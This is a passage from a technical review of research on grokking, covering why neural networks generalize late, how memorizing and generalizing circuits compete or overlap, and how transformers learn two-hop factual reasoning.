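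Finally, the change does not have to show up in the training loss. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 in which test accuracy rose from zero to above 90% while training cross-entropy varied by less than 8%. In a one-block transformer, training cross-entropy increased as the network generalized. Varma and colleagues describe grokking as a way to lower an already low loss further. A theory based on total loss still allows for these results, because a falling weight penalty can outweigh a rise in cross-entropy. However, these networks do not test the theory directly, because their updates had a fixed length and did not simply follow the slope of the loss.

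### Why the generalizing circuit is slower

Efficiency explains why the generalizing circuit eventually replaces the memorizing one, but not why this happens late. Varma and colleagues built the delay into their simulation through their choice of starting values, and they list the cause of the delay in real networks as an open question.

Kaarel and Dmitry argue informally that memorization consists of many small, nearly independent pieces, one for each example, and that training can find each piece quickly. In their account, the generalizing circuit is a single large mechanism that training hardly strengthens until enough of its parts work together. The experiment with the preselected connections fits this argument, because training those networks required less searching.

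The delay also depends on how easy the training data is to memorize. Prieto and colleagues gave their networks each number as a random string of 14 binary digits, instead of a separate input for every number. The training pairs became harder to memorize, and training and test accuracy rose together without any regularization, although the rule was still modular addition. So whether a generalizing circuit is slow to form, compared with memorization, depends on how the data is presented.

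None of this predicts how long a network will take to grok. Varma and colleagues could not explain why this time rises faster than exponentially as the training data shrinks, or how the starting weights determine which circuits training finds. Their explanation of the sharp jump also assumes that no circuits are partly general and moderately efficient. They consider this plausible for modular arithmetic, but expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits that differ widely in efficiency and in how fast training builds them.

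## Is there always a memorizing circuit to replace?

Networks can learn the rule behind their training data without memorizing the data first, and some models that never memorize anything still improve late on new data. The efficiency theory, however, starts from a network that has already memorized its data. Whether a network learns the rule by replacing a memorizing circuit depends on how it is trained.

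### Learning the rule without memorizing first

When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on at least 60% of the addition table, training and test loss fell together, but the networks still learned the Fourier multiplication algorithm. In the networks trained on 70% and 90% of the pairs, cosines at three or four key frequencies explained about 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 95% in the main network, which had grokked.

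The researchers could not produce grokking with a larger prime, p = 401. Networks trained on 30% of the table, about 48,000 pairs, generalized immediately at each of six weight decay settings. Networks trained on 20% also generalized immediately, while those trained on 5 or 10% overfit and never generalized. Networks may grok at some fraction between 10 and 20%, but the researchers did not test that range.

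Nanda and colleagues also trained a network to add five-digit numbers, with new random problems at every step. There are 10 billion possible pairs, so the network almost never saw the same one twice, and memorizing answers would not have helped. Training and test loss were the same, but both still fell in abrupt steps as the network learned individual digits of the answer. When they trained on a fixed set of 700 problems instead, the network grokked. So an ability can appear suddenly without any memorization, and the gap between training and test performance comes from repeating a limited set of examples.

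Changing the architecture can also remove the delay. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, trained transformers on 30% of the addition table for p = 113, the usual conditions for grokking. In one version, Yildirim rescaled the vector at each position to length 1 throughout the network and limited the size of the logits. Training and test accuracy then rose together, and the network still formed a Fourier circuit. In another version, attention always put equal weight on every symbol, which also removed the delay. Equal weights may help because they make the order of the two numbers largely irrelevant, so training on a + b also teaches the network b + a.

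The rescaled network fitted the training data perfectly on permutations of five objects, where order matters, but did not generalize in any run. So this restriction does not always prevent memorization, and it helped only where it suited the task.

### A race between two learning times

A network with too few weights to store its training data has to find the rule or fail. One might therefore expect grokking to begin as soon as a network is large enough to store everything. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that it begins only at larger sizes. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for division modulo p, using the ten primes from 97 to 139. For each size and prime, they measured two times:

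- Memorization time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random data. The inputs and answers are random symbols, so there is no rule to find, and there are as many examples as in the division training set.
- Generalization time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen division problems.

The smallest networks learned neither the training data nor the rule in the time allowed. Networks of intermediate size generalized without a delay, and their generalization time was shorter than their memorization time. As the networks grew, memorization time fell faster than generalization time, and the largest networks memorized first and grokked.

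Song and Ye estimated from the random data that their networks can store about 0.785 bits per weight. At p = 107, the answers in the training set take up about 38,000 bits, so a network with 49,000 weights should be able to store them. A network with 137,000 weights has nearly three times the capacity it needs, yet at least one of its ten runs generalized without a delay.

Their explanation is that a network may have room to memorize the data but find the rule before it has time to. Memorization time grew roughly exponentially with the share of the network's capacity that the data would fill. According to their formula, memorizing data that would fill 20% of the capacity takes about 110 epochs, and 40% takes about 1,000.

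The observed onset of grokking was the smallest network size at which all ten runs showed a delay. The size at which the two learning times crossed put the ten primes in almost the same order as the observed onset did, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But grokking consistently began in networks smaller than the crossing size, typically by about 32%.

This is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests. It comes from ten primes, and generalization time and the delay are measured from the same accuracy curves, so the prediction is not independent of the outcome. When Song and Ye varied weight decay, they could locate both the crossing and the onset in only 19 of 42 cases. In those cases, the crossing did not significantly improve on a prediction from the prime and weight decay alone. The shortest delays near the onset were only a few epochs, compared with thousands in Nanda and colleagues'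 networks.

Their accuracy measurements also make a delay harder to detect. They measured training accuracy while dropout switched off neurons, but test accuracy with all neurons active. On random data, measuring training accuracy without dropout made memorization appear 2 to 14 times faster, with the largest difference in narrow networks. Some of the small networks that seemed to generalize immediately may therefore have fitted their training data earlier than measured.

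Song and Ye then made a testable prediction by fitting a formula to each learning time and extrapolating to larger primes. A larger prime gives a larger training set, which takes longer to memorize, while generalization time falls slightly. For a network with a million weights, the formulas give about 11 epochs to memorize and 19 to generalize at p = 139, but 58 and 16 at p = 199. For primes above about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), generalization should be faster than memorization at every network size, so no network should grok consistently.

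At p = 193, 197 and 199, no tested network size showed a delay in all ten runs, as predicted. The prediction had five exceptions, at p = 173, 181 and 191. Grokking became less consistent but did not disappear. At p = 199, 30 of 190 runs still had a delay, including seven of the ten runs at one size. The prediction applies only to training on half of the table, since a smaller share would leave less to memorize.

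### Lazy and rich training

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain grokking without dividing the network into two circuits. A network starts with random features, which are the quantities its neurons compute from the input. In lazy training, the weights move so little that these features hardly change, and the network fits the data by combining them in different proportions. Its output is then approximately

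f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where x is the input, w₀ is the list of starting weights and w is the list of current weights. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) measures how strongly each weight affected the output at the start. In rich training, the features themselves change. On this account, a network groks if it first fits the training data with unsuitable starting features and only later develops suitable ones.

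Their main example is a two-layer network that has to learn the square of its input along one hidden direction. The network's output has a linear part and a quadratic part. The linear part is useless for this task, but the starting features favor it. Training therefore fits the examples with the linear part first, and the test loss rises. Later, the neurons' weights line up with the hidden direction, the linear part shrinks and the test loss falls. Training uses plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the parameter norm increases.

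Kumar and colleagues controlled the delay with one number, α, which multiplies the network's output. If α is large, tiny changes in the weights can fit the data, so the features stay as they were. If α is small, the weights have to move further and the features change early. Raising α lengthened the delay in the example, and lowering α removed it. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had used for modular addition, the delay almost vanished at α = 0.15.

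The starting features also matter. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept the inputs and replaced the correct answers with patterns that the starting features fit well, moderately or badly. The network generalized immediately on the first kind, grokked on the second and never generalized on the third. A lazy start therefore produces grokking only if the starting features are poor and there is enough data to learn better ones, but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

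Kumar and colleagues propose that the memorizing solutions in earlier studies belong to this early lazy stage. If so, the memorized answers come from starting features spread across the whole network, and the neurons that produce them can later help compute the rule. The network would still have a memorizing circuit in a loose sense, but it would not be a separate component that the generalizing circuit replaces.

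This account complements the efficiency theory more than it contradicts it. Varma and colleagues could not say why the generalizing circuit forms late, and a lazy start could be the reason. The experiment with α shows that output scale controls the delay in the transformer, but not that the transformer's features stay fixed while it memorizes. Kumar and colleagues also acknowledge that training with optimizers such as AdamW is less well understood.

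Later theoretical papers developed this idea. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* describes a fast stage of training that leads to the lazy solution and a slow stage that leads to the rich one. In its account, weight decay triggers or speeds up the change. *Position* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization, because smaller starting weights or larger target values can remove the delay in generalization.

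### Late improvement in linear models

A linear model's features stay fixed during training, so it cannot move from lazy to rich learning. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) showed in *Grokking in Linear Estimators* that it can still grok. They trained a linear model, the student, on example outputs from another linear model, the teacher, whose weights were random and fixed. They counted an answer as correct if its squared error was below a chosen threshold.

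The delay arises because a limited set of training examples varies less in some directions than new examples do. Suppose that an error in one such direction adds 0.01 to the training loss and 1 to the test loss, and that both amounts shrink steadily, tenfold every 1,000 steps. If the model counts as accurate once its loss falls to 0.001, it becomes accurate on the training data after 1,000 steps and on new data after 3,000.

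Levi and colleagues calculated that, for random inputs, the test loss late in training is about 1/(1 − √λ)² times the training loss, where λ is the number of inputs to the model divided by the number of training examples. With ten times as many examples as inputs, this factor is about 2. With 11% more examples than inputs, it is about 380, so the delay is much longer. With fewer examples than inputs, the model never generalizes perfectly. Levi and colleagues conclude that the late rise in accuracy results from the threshold and does not indicate a change from memorization to understanding.

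Other researchers have found grokking in similarly simple models. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports it in linear models and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyzes a model that groks without regularization, slingshots or rounding errors. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on squared weights.

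These models show that accuracy curves alone are not evidence that one mechanism replaced another. But they do not explain modular addition, which a purely linear model cannot learn. A steady decline also does not match the test loss in Nanda and colleagues' main network, which stayed high for thousands of epochs and then dropped.

### Escape by random noise

In another linear account, grokking depends on a chance event. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) studied a three-layer linear network with 170 weights, trained to learn two features with a penalty on squared weights. Learning a feature at full strength lowers the total loss, but learning it very weakly raises the loss, because the penalty grows by more than the error falls. A network that lacks the feature therefore has to pass through a stage of higher loss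 to acquire it. Gradient descent alone does not take the network through this stage, but the noise from training on small random batches occasionally does.

The network learned both features in about 10 epochs from random starting weights. When Ersoy and Wiesner started it from weights that contained only one feature, it took about 5,500 epochs to learn the second, which it then did abruptly. When it started with neither feature, it needed more than 10,000 epochs and improved in two separate jumps. The waits grew exponentially as the noise decreased, as the physics of noise-driven escape predicts.

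In a further experiment, the network trained on only 25 noisy examples, which it could not memorize because it was linear. Its test error stayed well above its training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell close to the training error when the network learned the second feature. Ersoy and Wiesner conclude that grokking does not require memorization. But the training error also fell then, so the network had not yet fitted its examples as well as it could, which makes this only a partial case of grokking by the usual definition.

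The long waits also depended on starting points that the researchers had chosen to trap the network. This mechanism cannot explain grokking in the networks of Nanda and colleagues, because those networks were trained without random batches.

### Trimming a circuit that already works

Weights can also disappear late in training without having stored any memorized answers. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) examined a graph neural network, which passes information between the connected points of a graph. The network learned two steps of the Bellman–Ford algorithm for finding shortest paths. For each point, a step of the algorithm adds every neighbor's distance from the source to the length of the connection and keeps the smallest total. The team trained the network on a few graphs with up to six points and tested it on hundreds with up to 200.

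The network generalized after about 1,000 epochs, almost as soon as it had fitted the training data. The circuit it used at that point was much larger than the final one, which had only 10 of the network's 18,240 connections. Those 10 connections could not do the task alone until about epoch 3,000. In the meantime, a penalty on the absolute size of the weights removed the other connections. The team found that the removed connections had been necessary parts of the earlier circuit, not remnants of memorization.

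A late fall in parameter norm, or a shrinking set of active neurons, may not show that training is removing a memorizing circuit, because training may instead be simplifying a circuit that already generalizes. In modular addition, evidence for removal has to come from measurements that separate memorized answers from the Fourier circuit, such as restricted and excluded loss. The choice of penalty also matters. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, their networks never grokked.

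### One phenomenon or several?

Ersoy and Wiesner suggest that "grokking" may cover several mechanisms that only look alike, and the evidence supports them. The word refers to the shape of two accuracy curves, and a linear model can produce the same shape while improving at a steady rate. Barez and colleagues give the usual account, in which a generalizing circuit replaces memorization. That account is reasonable for small networks trained on a limited part of the addition table, but it does not follow from the curves.

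Lazy training and competition between circuits are harder to tell apart, and both may occur in modular addition. Neither excluded loss nor the experiment with α shows whether the memorized answers came from separate neurons or from the early features of neurons that later joined the Fourier circuit.

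## What is left of memorization after grokking?

A network can keep what it memorized even after it comes to rely on its generalizing circuit. Very little memorization remains in modular addition networks trained on correct answers with weight decay, but networks whose training data contains wrong answers often keep theirs. In some of these networks, the memorization is in separate neurons that researchers can remove. In others, it depends on the same steps the network uses to apply the rule.

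### A faint remainder in modular addition

The efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues predicts full removal only if κ, which sets how fast a circuit's output grows as its weights grow, is at least 2. Below that, a weak remainder survives, and the theory also predicts its size. Each circuit's final strength is proportional to

P^(−2κ/(2 − κ)),

where P is the norm that the circuit needs at a strength of 1. In their simulation κ was 1.2, which makes the exponent −3. The memorizing circuit needed twice the norm of the generalizing one, so it should keep one eighth of the generalizing circuit's strength. If it needed four times the norm, it would keep 1/64. The remainder shrinks quickly as memorizing becomes less efficient, but it never reaches zero.

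Varma and colleagues tracked both circuits in a real modular addition network by splitting its logits into waves in a + b − c and a remainder, which they attributed to memorization. By about step 1,500, the waves gave the correct answer a higher logit than the remainder did. After step 4,000, the remainder contributed almost nothing to the correct answer's logit, yet the test loss kept falling. They inferred that training was still removing the wrong logits that memorization produces on unseen pairs, as in the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues described. This method tends to underestimate memorization, because both circuits favor the correct answer on training pairs and the waves can include some of the memorized logits.

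The memorization that survives cleanup no longer affects the answers. Deleting everything except the key frequencies from Nanda and colleagues' finished network hardly changed its loss. More memorization remains with less training data. In the ungrokking experiments, the ratio of the wave logit to the memorized logit rose smoothly over six orders of magnitude as the number of training pairs increased. This smooth change is more consistent with the version of the theory in which a weak remnant survives than with the version in which one circuit takes over completely.

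### Learning the rule and the errors

In ordinary grokking, the generalizing circuit gets every training example right, so memorization becomes redundant. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) made memorization necessary by adding wrong answers to the training data. They trained a network on half of the addition table modulo 97, about 4,700 pairs. About 1,650 of these pairs (35%) had random answers, which a network can fit only by memorizing them. The network had one hidden layer of 500 neurons that square their input, and it trained for 2,000 steps.

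Without weight decay, the network was nearly 100% accurate on unseen pairs and also reproduced nearly all the wrong answers for the mislabeled training pairs. The generalizing circuit had replaced the memorizing circuit wherever the rule applied, but the memorizing circuit still determined the answers to the mislabeled pairs.

Doshi and colleagues could tell the two circuits apart because neurons that compute the rule have wave-shaped weights. They split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies, squared each wave's share of the total power and added up the squares. This sum, called the inverse participation ratio, is 1/97 if the power is spread evenly and much higher if one frequency dominates. The neurons fell into a high-ratio group and a low-ratio group.

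The team then removed neurons one at a time. Removing the neurons with the lowest ratios first steadily reduced accuracy on the mislabeled pairs, while accuracy on unseen pairs and correctly labeled training pairs stayed high. When the neurons with the highest ratios were removed first, accuracy on unseen pairs fell, but the network still gave the wrong answers it had learned for the mislabeled pairs. This is direct evidence that the two circuits used largely different neurons.

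Weight decay changed how much memorization survived:

| Weight decay | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Training accuracy | Wrong answers memorized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Near 100% | Near 100% | Nearly all |
| 5 | Near 100% | Between 70 and 90% | Some |
| 15 | Near 100% | About 65% | None |
| 20 | Chance | Chance | None |

At a weight decay of 15, the network gave the true sums for the mislabeled pairs, even though it was trained on false ones. At 20, it learned the rule and then lost it, because its weights shrank toward zero. These settings are extreme. At the learning rate used, a weight decay of 15 shrinks every weight by 15% per step, compared with 0.1% in Nanda and colleagues' experiment.

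With enough weight decay, the generalizing circuit took over before the network lost the wrong answers it had memorized. The network first grokked and reached high accuracy on both training and unseen pairs. Later, losing the wrong answers made its training accuracy drop suddenly from 100% to about 65%.

Doshi and colleagues say that weight decay converts memorizing neurons into generalizing ones. Their main evidence is that networks trained with more weight decay end up with more wave-shaped neurons. This shows that the proportions change, but showing that individual neurons switch roles would require tracking them through training. Nanda had left the same question open for his own network.

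Even with strong weight decay, at a setting of 15, a trace of memorization remained. The logits for mislabeled training pairs still had a second, much lower peak at the wrong answer. Batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's output during training, left far more memorization in place. The low-ratio neurons survived even in networks that no longer reproduced any wrong answers, because training had only reduced their output.

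The two groups of neurons were also partly dependent on each other. With little or no weight decay, the low-ratio neurons helped cancel the unwanted terms that squaring neurons produce, so removing them could raise the test loss even though accuracy stayed high.

### Memorization that uses the rule's own steps

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, found a much closer connection between the two in small transformers. One of their tasks was to add four-digit numbers. They trained the models on 40,000 problems and gave 5% of them a sum in which every digit was wrong.

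These networks generalized before they memorized, the opposite order from grokking. By step 4,000, the network gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabeled problems, although it had never seen their correct sums. It began to memorize the wrong answers only after step 5,000. By the end of training, it reproduced them almost perfectly and still solved new problems.

The network still computed something close to the right answer to mislabeled problems, then replaced it with the memorized answer. Du and colleagues found this by applying the network's output layer to its intermediate activations, a method called the logit lens. At layer 2, the method gave the correct first digit for about 50% of the mislabeled problems and the memorized digit for about 10%. At layer 3, it gave the correct digit for about 0% and the memorized digit for about 100%.

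The second task showed that memorization can depend on this calculation. The network learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To answer a new question like this, it has to work out that Adam's mentor is Drew and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen. Drew is the bridge entity, the intermediate result that connects the two facts. The network could memorize a wrong answer without identifying Drew, by connecting the whole question directly to the wrong name.

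Du and colleagues tested whether it did so by deleting the bridge entity from the network's activations:

1. At a given layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that identifies the bridge entity from the activations.
2. They removed the directions in the activations that the probe relied on, and repeated both steps until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time. This rarely took more than three rounds.
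3. They put the altered activations back, let the network finish its calculation and measured the probability it gave to the expected answer.

For comparison, they also removed a random direction and the average direction of all bridge entities. Removing the bridge entity made the memorized wrong answers substantially less likely, especially at layer 2, and harmed correct answers on new questions even more. The memorized answers therefore depended partly on the bridge entity, but the network also had other ways to retrieve them.

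The researchers reached a similar conclusion by disabling the attention heads that carried the names and relations needed for the reasoning. Performance on new questions fell sharply, while recall of memorized answers fell less. They conclude that memorized answers are spread over many parts of the input and several intermediate results, so no single part is essential.

In the addition network, memorization worked by slightly altering neurons that already helped to add. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The true sum of 3536 and 4028 is 7564, so the neuron's activation for this problem was high before memorization, at 2.07. It fell to 0.18 after the network memorized the wrong sum, 6108, but the neuron's overall pattern of responses hardly changed. When Du and colleagues restored the MLP neurons' activations to their values from before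 memorization, the network largely lost its memorized answers but kept its ability to add.

Two differences could explain why the circuits were separable in Doshi and colleagues' study but intertwined in Du and colleagues'. Du and colleagues' networks already had a working rule when they began to memorize, so they could build on it. A network that groks memorizes first, when it has few intermediate results of the rule to use. Doshi and colleagues' main network also had only one hidden layer, so its hidden neurons had no earlier results to reuse. Neither study varied the order of learning while keeping the task and architecture the same, so it is unclear which difference matters more.

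### Forgetting selected examples

If memorized examples and general knowledge share the same parts of a network, erasing the examples should damage the knowledge. Machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples without training a new network, can test this. *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners* (Liang and Li, 2025) applied several unlearning methods to image classifiers both before grokking, at the point where an engineer would normally stop training, and after grokking, typically at around step 500,000.

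The networks sorted small photographs into ten classes. Liang and Li chose two classes and tried to make each network forget 15% or 50% of the images in them. The table shows one of the clearest results, from the attempt to make a ResNet, a common type of image network, forget 15%. The method, Fisher forgetting, adds noise to the weights that matter most for the chosen images.

| Accuracy on | Stopped early: before | Stopped early: after | Grokked: before | Grokked: after |
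| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Images to forget | 86% | 84% | 100% | 80% |
| Other training images | 79% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| New images | 74% | 72% | 81% | 81% |

Before unlearning, the grokked network classified every training image correctly but only 81% of new ones, so grokking must have left many individual images memorized. Afterward, its accuracy on the images it was made to unlearn was about the same as on new images, roughly what one would expect if it had never trained on them. Its accuracy on other images barely fell.

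Liang and Li conclude that grokked networks store knowledge in more separate parts. Their evidence is a comparison between the weight changes that the chosen images would cause in training and those that the other images would cause. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the similarity was 0.999 in the ResNet whose training stopped early and 0.426 in the grokked one. In a simpler convolutional network, the similarity fell from 0.990 to 0.521.

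This is weaker evidence about grokking than it appears, because the two stages also differ in how well the network fits its training data. A network that classifies every training image correctly has only small, image-specific errors left to correct, which alone could make the weight changes less similar. A better comparison would use a network that has fitted all its training images but has not yet grokked.

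The other results were also less clear. Forgetting half of the chosen classes by gradient ascent, which trains the network to get those images wrong, reduced the grokked ResNet's accuracy on new images to 16%. In the convolutional network, another method reduced accuracy on the 15% of images to be forgotten to 3.7%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Accuracy on new images also fell from 65% to 28%, so the method damaged the network's general ability rather than making it forget selectively.

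Liang and Li report a similar advantage in Phi-1.5, a language model they trained on profiles of fictional authors. The model as a whole did not grok, so they called an example "locally grokked" if its loss hardly fell after epoch 20. The model forgot these examples more easily. But it had learned them early, whereas grokking means generalizing late, so the result is weak evidence about how grokking affects memorization.

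### When generalization collapses again

Continued training can also undo grokking, even on the same data. Prakash and Martin (2026) call this anti-grokking in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, and they first described it in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025). It differs from ungrokking, in which a model stops generalizing because researchers remove training examples.

Prakash and Martin's main network learned to recognize handwritten digits from 1,000 images. It started with unusually large weights and trained without weight decay for 10 million steps. Test accuracy peaked at around step 1 million and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy fell only slightly and then stayed near its peak for a long time. In a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%.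 Both declines ended well above chance, which is 10% for the digits and under 1% for modular addition, although Prakash and Martin describe them as collapses to chance.

They detected the collapse without test data by looking for what they call correlation traps. They randomly shuffled the entries of each weight matrix and calculated the matrix's eigenvalues, which measure how strongly it acts along its main directions. The eigenvalues of a matrix of ordinary random numbers stay within a known range, and a trap is an eigenvalue far above it. Because shuffling destroys any arrangement of the weights, a trap has to come from the values themselves, such as a few enormous weights. In a layer with 200 inputs and 200 outputs, one weight about 28 times the standard deviation of the rest is enough to produce a trap.

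No layer had any traps before or during grokking. After the collapse, the modular addition network averaged 4.9 traps per weight matrix. The digit network's first layer averaged 7.5 without weight decay and 2 with it. The traps appeared at about the same time as the collapse, which makes them a useful warning sign but does not prove that they caused it. The digit network trained with weight decay also had traps, but its accuracy hardly fell. Prakash and Martin's second measure, an exponent α that describes how the largest eigenvalues are distributed, was close to 2 when the modular addition network generalized best. It is harder to use because after the collapse it rose in that network and fell in the digit network.

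The digit network seems to have memorized again, in a new form. The strongest pattern in its first layer looked like noise before grokking, a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and something like an 8 after accuracy collapsed. Prakash and Martin take this as a sign that the network had stored typical training images.

In modular addition, the old memorizing circuit did not simply return when accuracy collapsed after grokking. Before grokking, the attention heads responded differently to the first and second numbers. After grokking, they responded to both in the same way, and they still did after the collapse. Frequencies 6, 16 and 49 were the strongest in all three phases, but their share of the embedding's power rose from 28% before grokking to 89% at peak accuracy, then fell to 12% after the collapse.

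Prakash and Martin's measurements of the logits suggest that the network still had the rule after the collapse, although they describe the collapse as catastrophic forgetting. Averaged over all pairs, the correct answer still had the highest logit, and the strongest wave had about 48 times as much power as at peak accuracy. The generalizing circuit may therefore have survived, but large, irregular weights overrode it on many pairs.

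## Is the generalizing circuit built from new parts or existing ones?

In modular addition, researchers cannot easily test whether the generalizing circuit reuses parts of the memorizing circuit, because nobody knows the memorizing circuit's steps in much detail. Tasks that combine several facts make this easier to test. A network that solves them step by step has to compute an intermediate result, and researchers can look for that result before and after grokking.

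### Two-hop questions

Du and colleagues' question about the crush of Adam's mentor is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts. "What is the birth year of Barack's wife?" is also a two-hop question, with Michelle as the bridge entity. A network can find Michelle first and then look up her birth year, or it can store 1964 as the answer to the whole question.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained transformers on such questions about an invented world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, 40,000 in all. The networks learned every fact individually. They also trained on two-hop questions, but these drew on only 95% of the facts (the familiar facts). The other 5% (the held-out facts) never appeared in a two-hop question during training.

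In one run, the training data contained 273,600 two-hop questions. Training accuracy passed 99% at around step 14,000, and until then the network had answered at most 9.2% of new questions about familiar facts correctly. It needed about 50 times as many steps to answer nearly all of them. It made no progress on questions that combined two held-out facts, even after 2 million steps.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced single activations with their values from a slightly different question and recorded how often the answer changed. They also used the logit lens to read intermediate activations. The network had eight layers and received each question as three symbols, for instance "Barack", "wife" and "birth year". After grokking, the first five layers retrieved "Michelle" at the position of "wife" and kept "birth year" at its own position. The last three layers used both to retrieve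 1964.

Only the second half of this circuit was new. The bridge entity could already be read from layer 5 before grokking began, but replacing the activation there had little effect on the answer until grokking, when the effect grew much stronger. Wang and colleagues infer that the network at first mostly mapped the whole question directly to its answer, and that the upper layers then learned to look up the second fact.

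The bridge entity was present early because of the order in which these transformers process symbols. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* that each position can draw only on earlier positions, so the activations at "wife" are identical whether the question stops there or goes on to "birth year". When the network learns the single fact that Barack's wife is Michelle, it also learns to compute Michelle at that position in every two-hop question that starts the same way.

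### A readable result may not be usable

The first hop still had to change before the rest of the network could use it. Ye and colleagues trained networks on similar data and could read the correct bridge entity at layer 5 for 92% of familiar facts while the networks were still only memorizing. They then moved this activation from one question into another. If the activation stands for Michelle, moving it into a question about the employer of Tom's sister should make the network answer with Michelle's employer. This almost never worked in the memorizing networks, but it began to work once the networks could answer new questions.

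Over the same period, the activations for the same entity became more alike across different facts. "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" both lead to Michelle, but in a memorizing network they would produce quite different activations, even if the logit lens decodes both as "Michelle." Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, replaced the bridge entity's activation with one for the same entity from a different fact. The share of answers unchanged by this swap rose along with accuracy on new questions. The network had kept the first hop but standardized its result, so a single lookup in the upper layers could work for every route to Michelle.

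### Composition and comparison

The circuit for two-hop questions has to store many facts twice. The lower layers hold them for the first hop, and the upper layers need a second copy of any fact that serves as a second hop. The circuit still stores less than a memorizing network does. With the data above, a memorizing network has to store 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop answers, while the generalizing circuit stores at most 80,000 facts. Wang and colleagues therefore explain the change from memorizing to generalizing with the efficiency theory of Varma and colleagues.

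The advantage depends on the number of two-hop questions per fact. When the researchers enlarged the invented world but kept that ratio fixed, the delay in generalization relative to memorization hardly changed. With 18 two-hop questions per familiar fact, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. The researchers suggest that the distribution of the data, not its size, determines whether a network groks.

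The need for a second copy also explains why the model fails on held-out facts. No training question used a held-out fact as its second hop, so training never stored those facts in the upper layers.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to make comparisons, such as deciding which of two people is younger. The networks grokked again, and this time they also succeeded on held-out facts. The circuit looks up both ages in parallel in the lower layers and compares them in the upper layers. Both lookups need only one copy of the facts, so a held-out fact is as accessible as any other.

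The comparison circuit had less to build on. The bridge entity was readable from the start, but the two values became readable at layer 5 only gradually during grokking. The order of the symbols probably explains this. A single fact gave the person first and then the attribute, while a comparison gave the attribute first, so learning the fact did not produce the activations that the comparison needed.

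### Adding facts to an existing path

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that grokking mainly brings more facts into an existing path. They studied weight-sharing transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, so one stored copy of a fact can in principle serve either hop of a two-hop question. Wang and colleagues had already found that such a network eventually answers questions about held-out facts.

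He and colleagues also used 40,000 invented facts and held 2,000 of them out of two-hop training. Their network fitted the training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge entity began to appear in its middle layers for questions about held-out facts. The network then learned to use that entity, and its accuracy stabilized after about 1 million steps.

He and colleagues compared the grokked network with one that received extra two-hop questions, each combining a held-out fact with a familiar one. The held-out fact came first in some of these questions and second in others, but only the test questions combined two held-out facts. The network with the extra questions succeeded without the long delay. Within 300,000 steps, the correct bridge entity appeared in its middle layers whenever it answered a test question correctly, just as in the grokked network.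 He and colleagues conclude that both networks follow the same inference path. They think training establishes this path early for familiar facts, and grokking gradually integrates the held-out ones.

This is limited evidence for reuse. The non-grokked network was a separate network trained on richer data, not an earlier stage of the grokked one. The logit lens shows that both networks find the bridge entity, but Ye and colleagues' results show that an entity that can be read from a network's activations may play no part in its answer. He and colleagues also used 18 two-hop questions per familiar fact, the ratio at which Wang and colleagues' network generalized before it had fitted its training data. The path for familiar facts may therefore never have had to replace a memorizing circuit.

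With fewer questions, the path formed later. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained weight-sharing transformers on 273,600 two-hop questions, where He and colleagues' ratio would have given 684,000. At first, the networks answered the training questions, but the bridge entity was not reliably readable. It became readable when they began to answer new questions about familiar facts. The networks fitted the training data after about 100 epochs and succeeded on held-out facts last, after roughly 10,000. So the first improvement on new questions seems to involve a new path, and the second seems to extend it to more facts.

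### Fake grokking

A network's accuracy curves can also show grokking even if the network hasn't formed this path. In another run, He and colleagues added questions in which the held-out facts appeared only as second hops. Accuracy on the test questions again rose long after the network had fitted its training data, but when the network answered correctly, its middle layers did not represent the correct bridge entity. They call this fake grokking.

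The missing bridge entity would be weak evidence by itself, since the network could represent it in a form that the logit lens cannot read. To strengthen the case, the researchers trained both kinds of network on 2,000 new facts, 8,000 familiar ones, and the two-hop questions that could be built from the familiar facts. They then tested the networks on two-hop questions that involved the new facts.

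Networks with the real circuit could use a new fact as the first hop almost immediately, finding the new bridge entity and then looking up a familiar fact about it. When the new fact was the second hop, they still found the correct bridge entity but failed to complete the answer. The fake-grokked network memorized the new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

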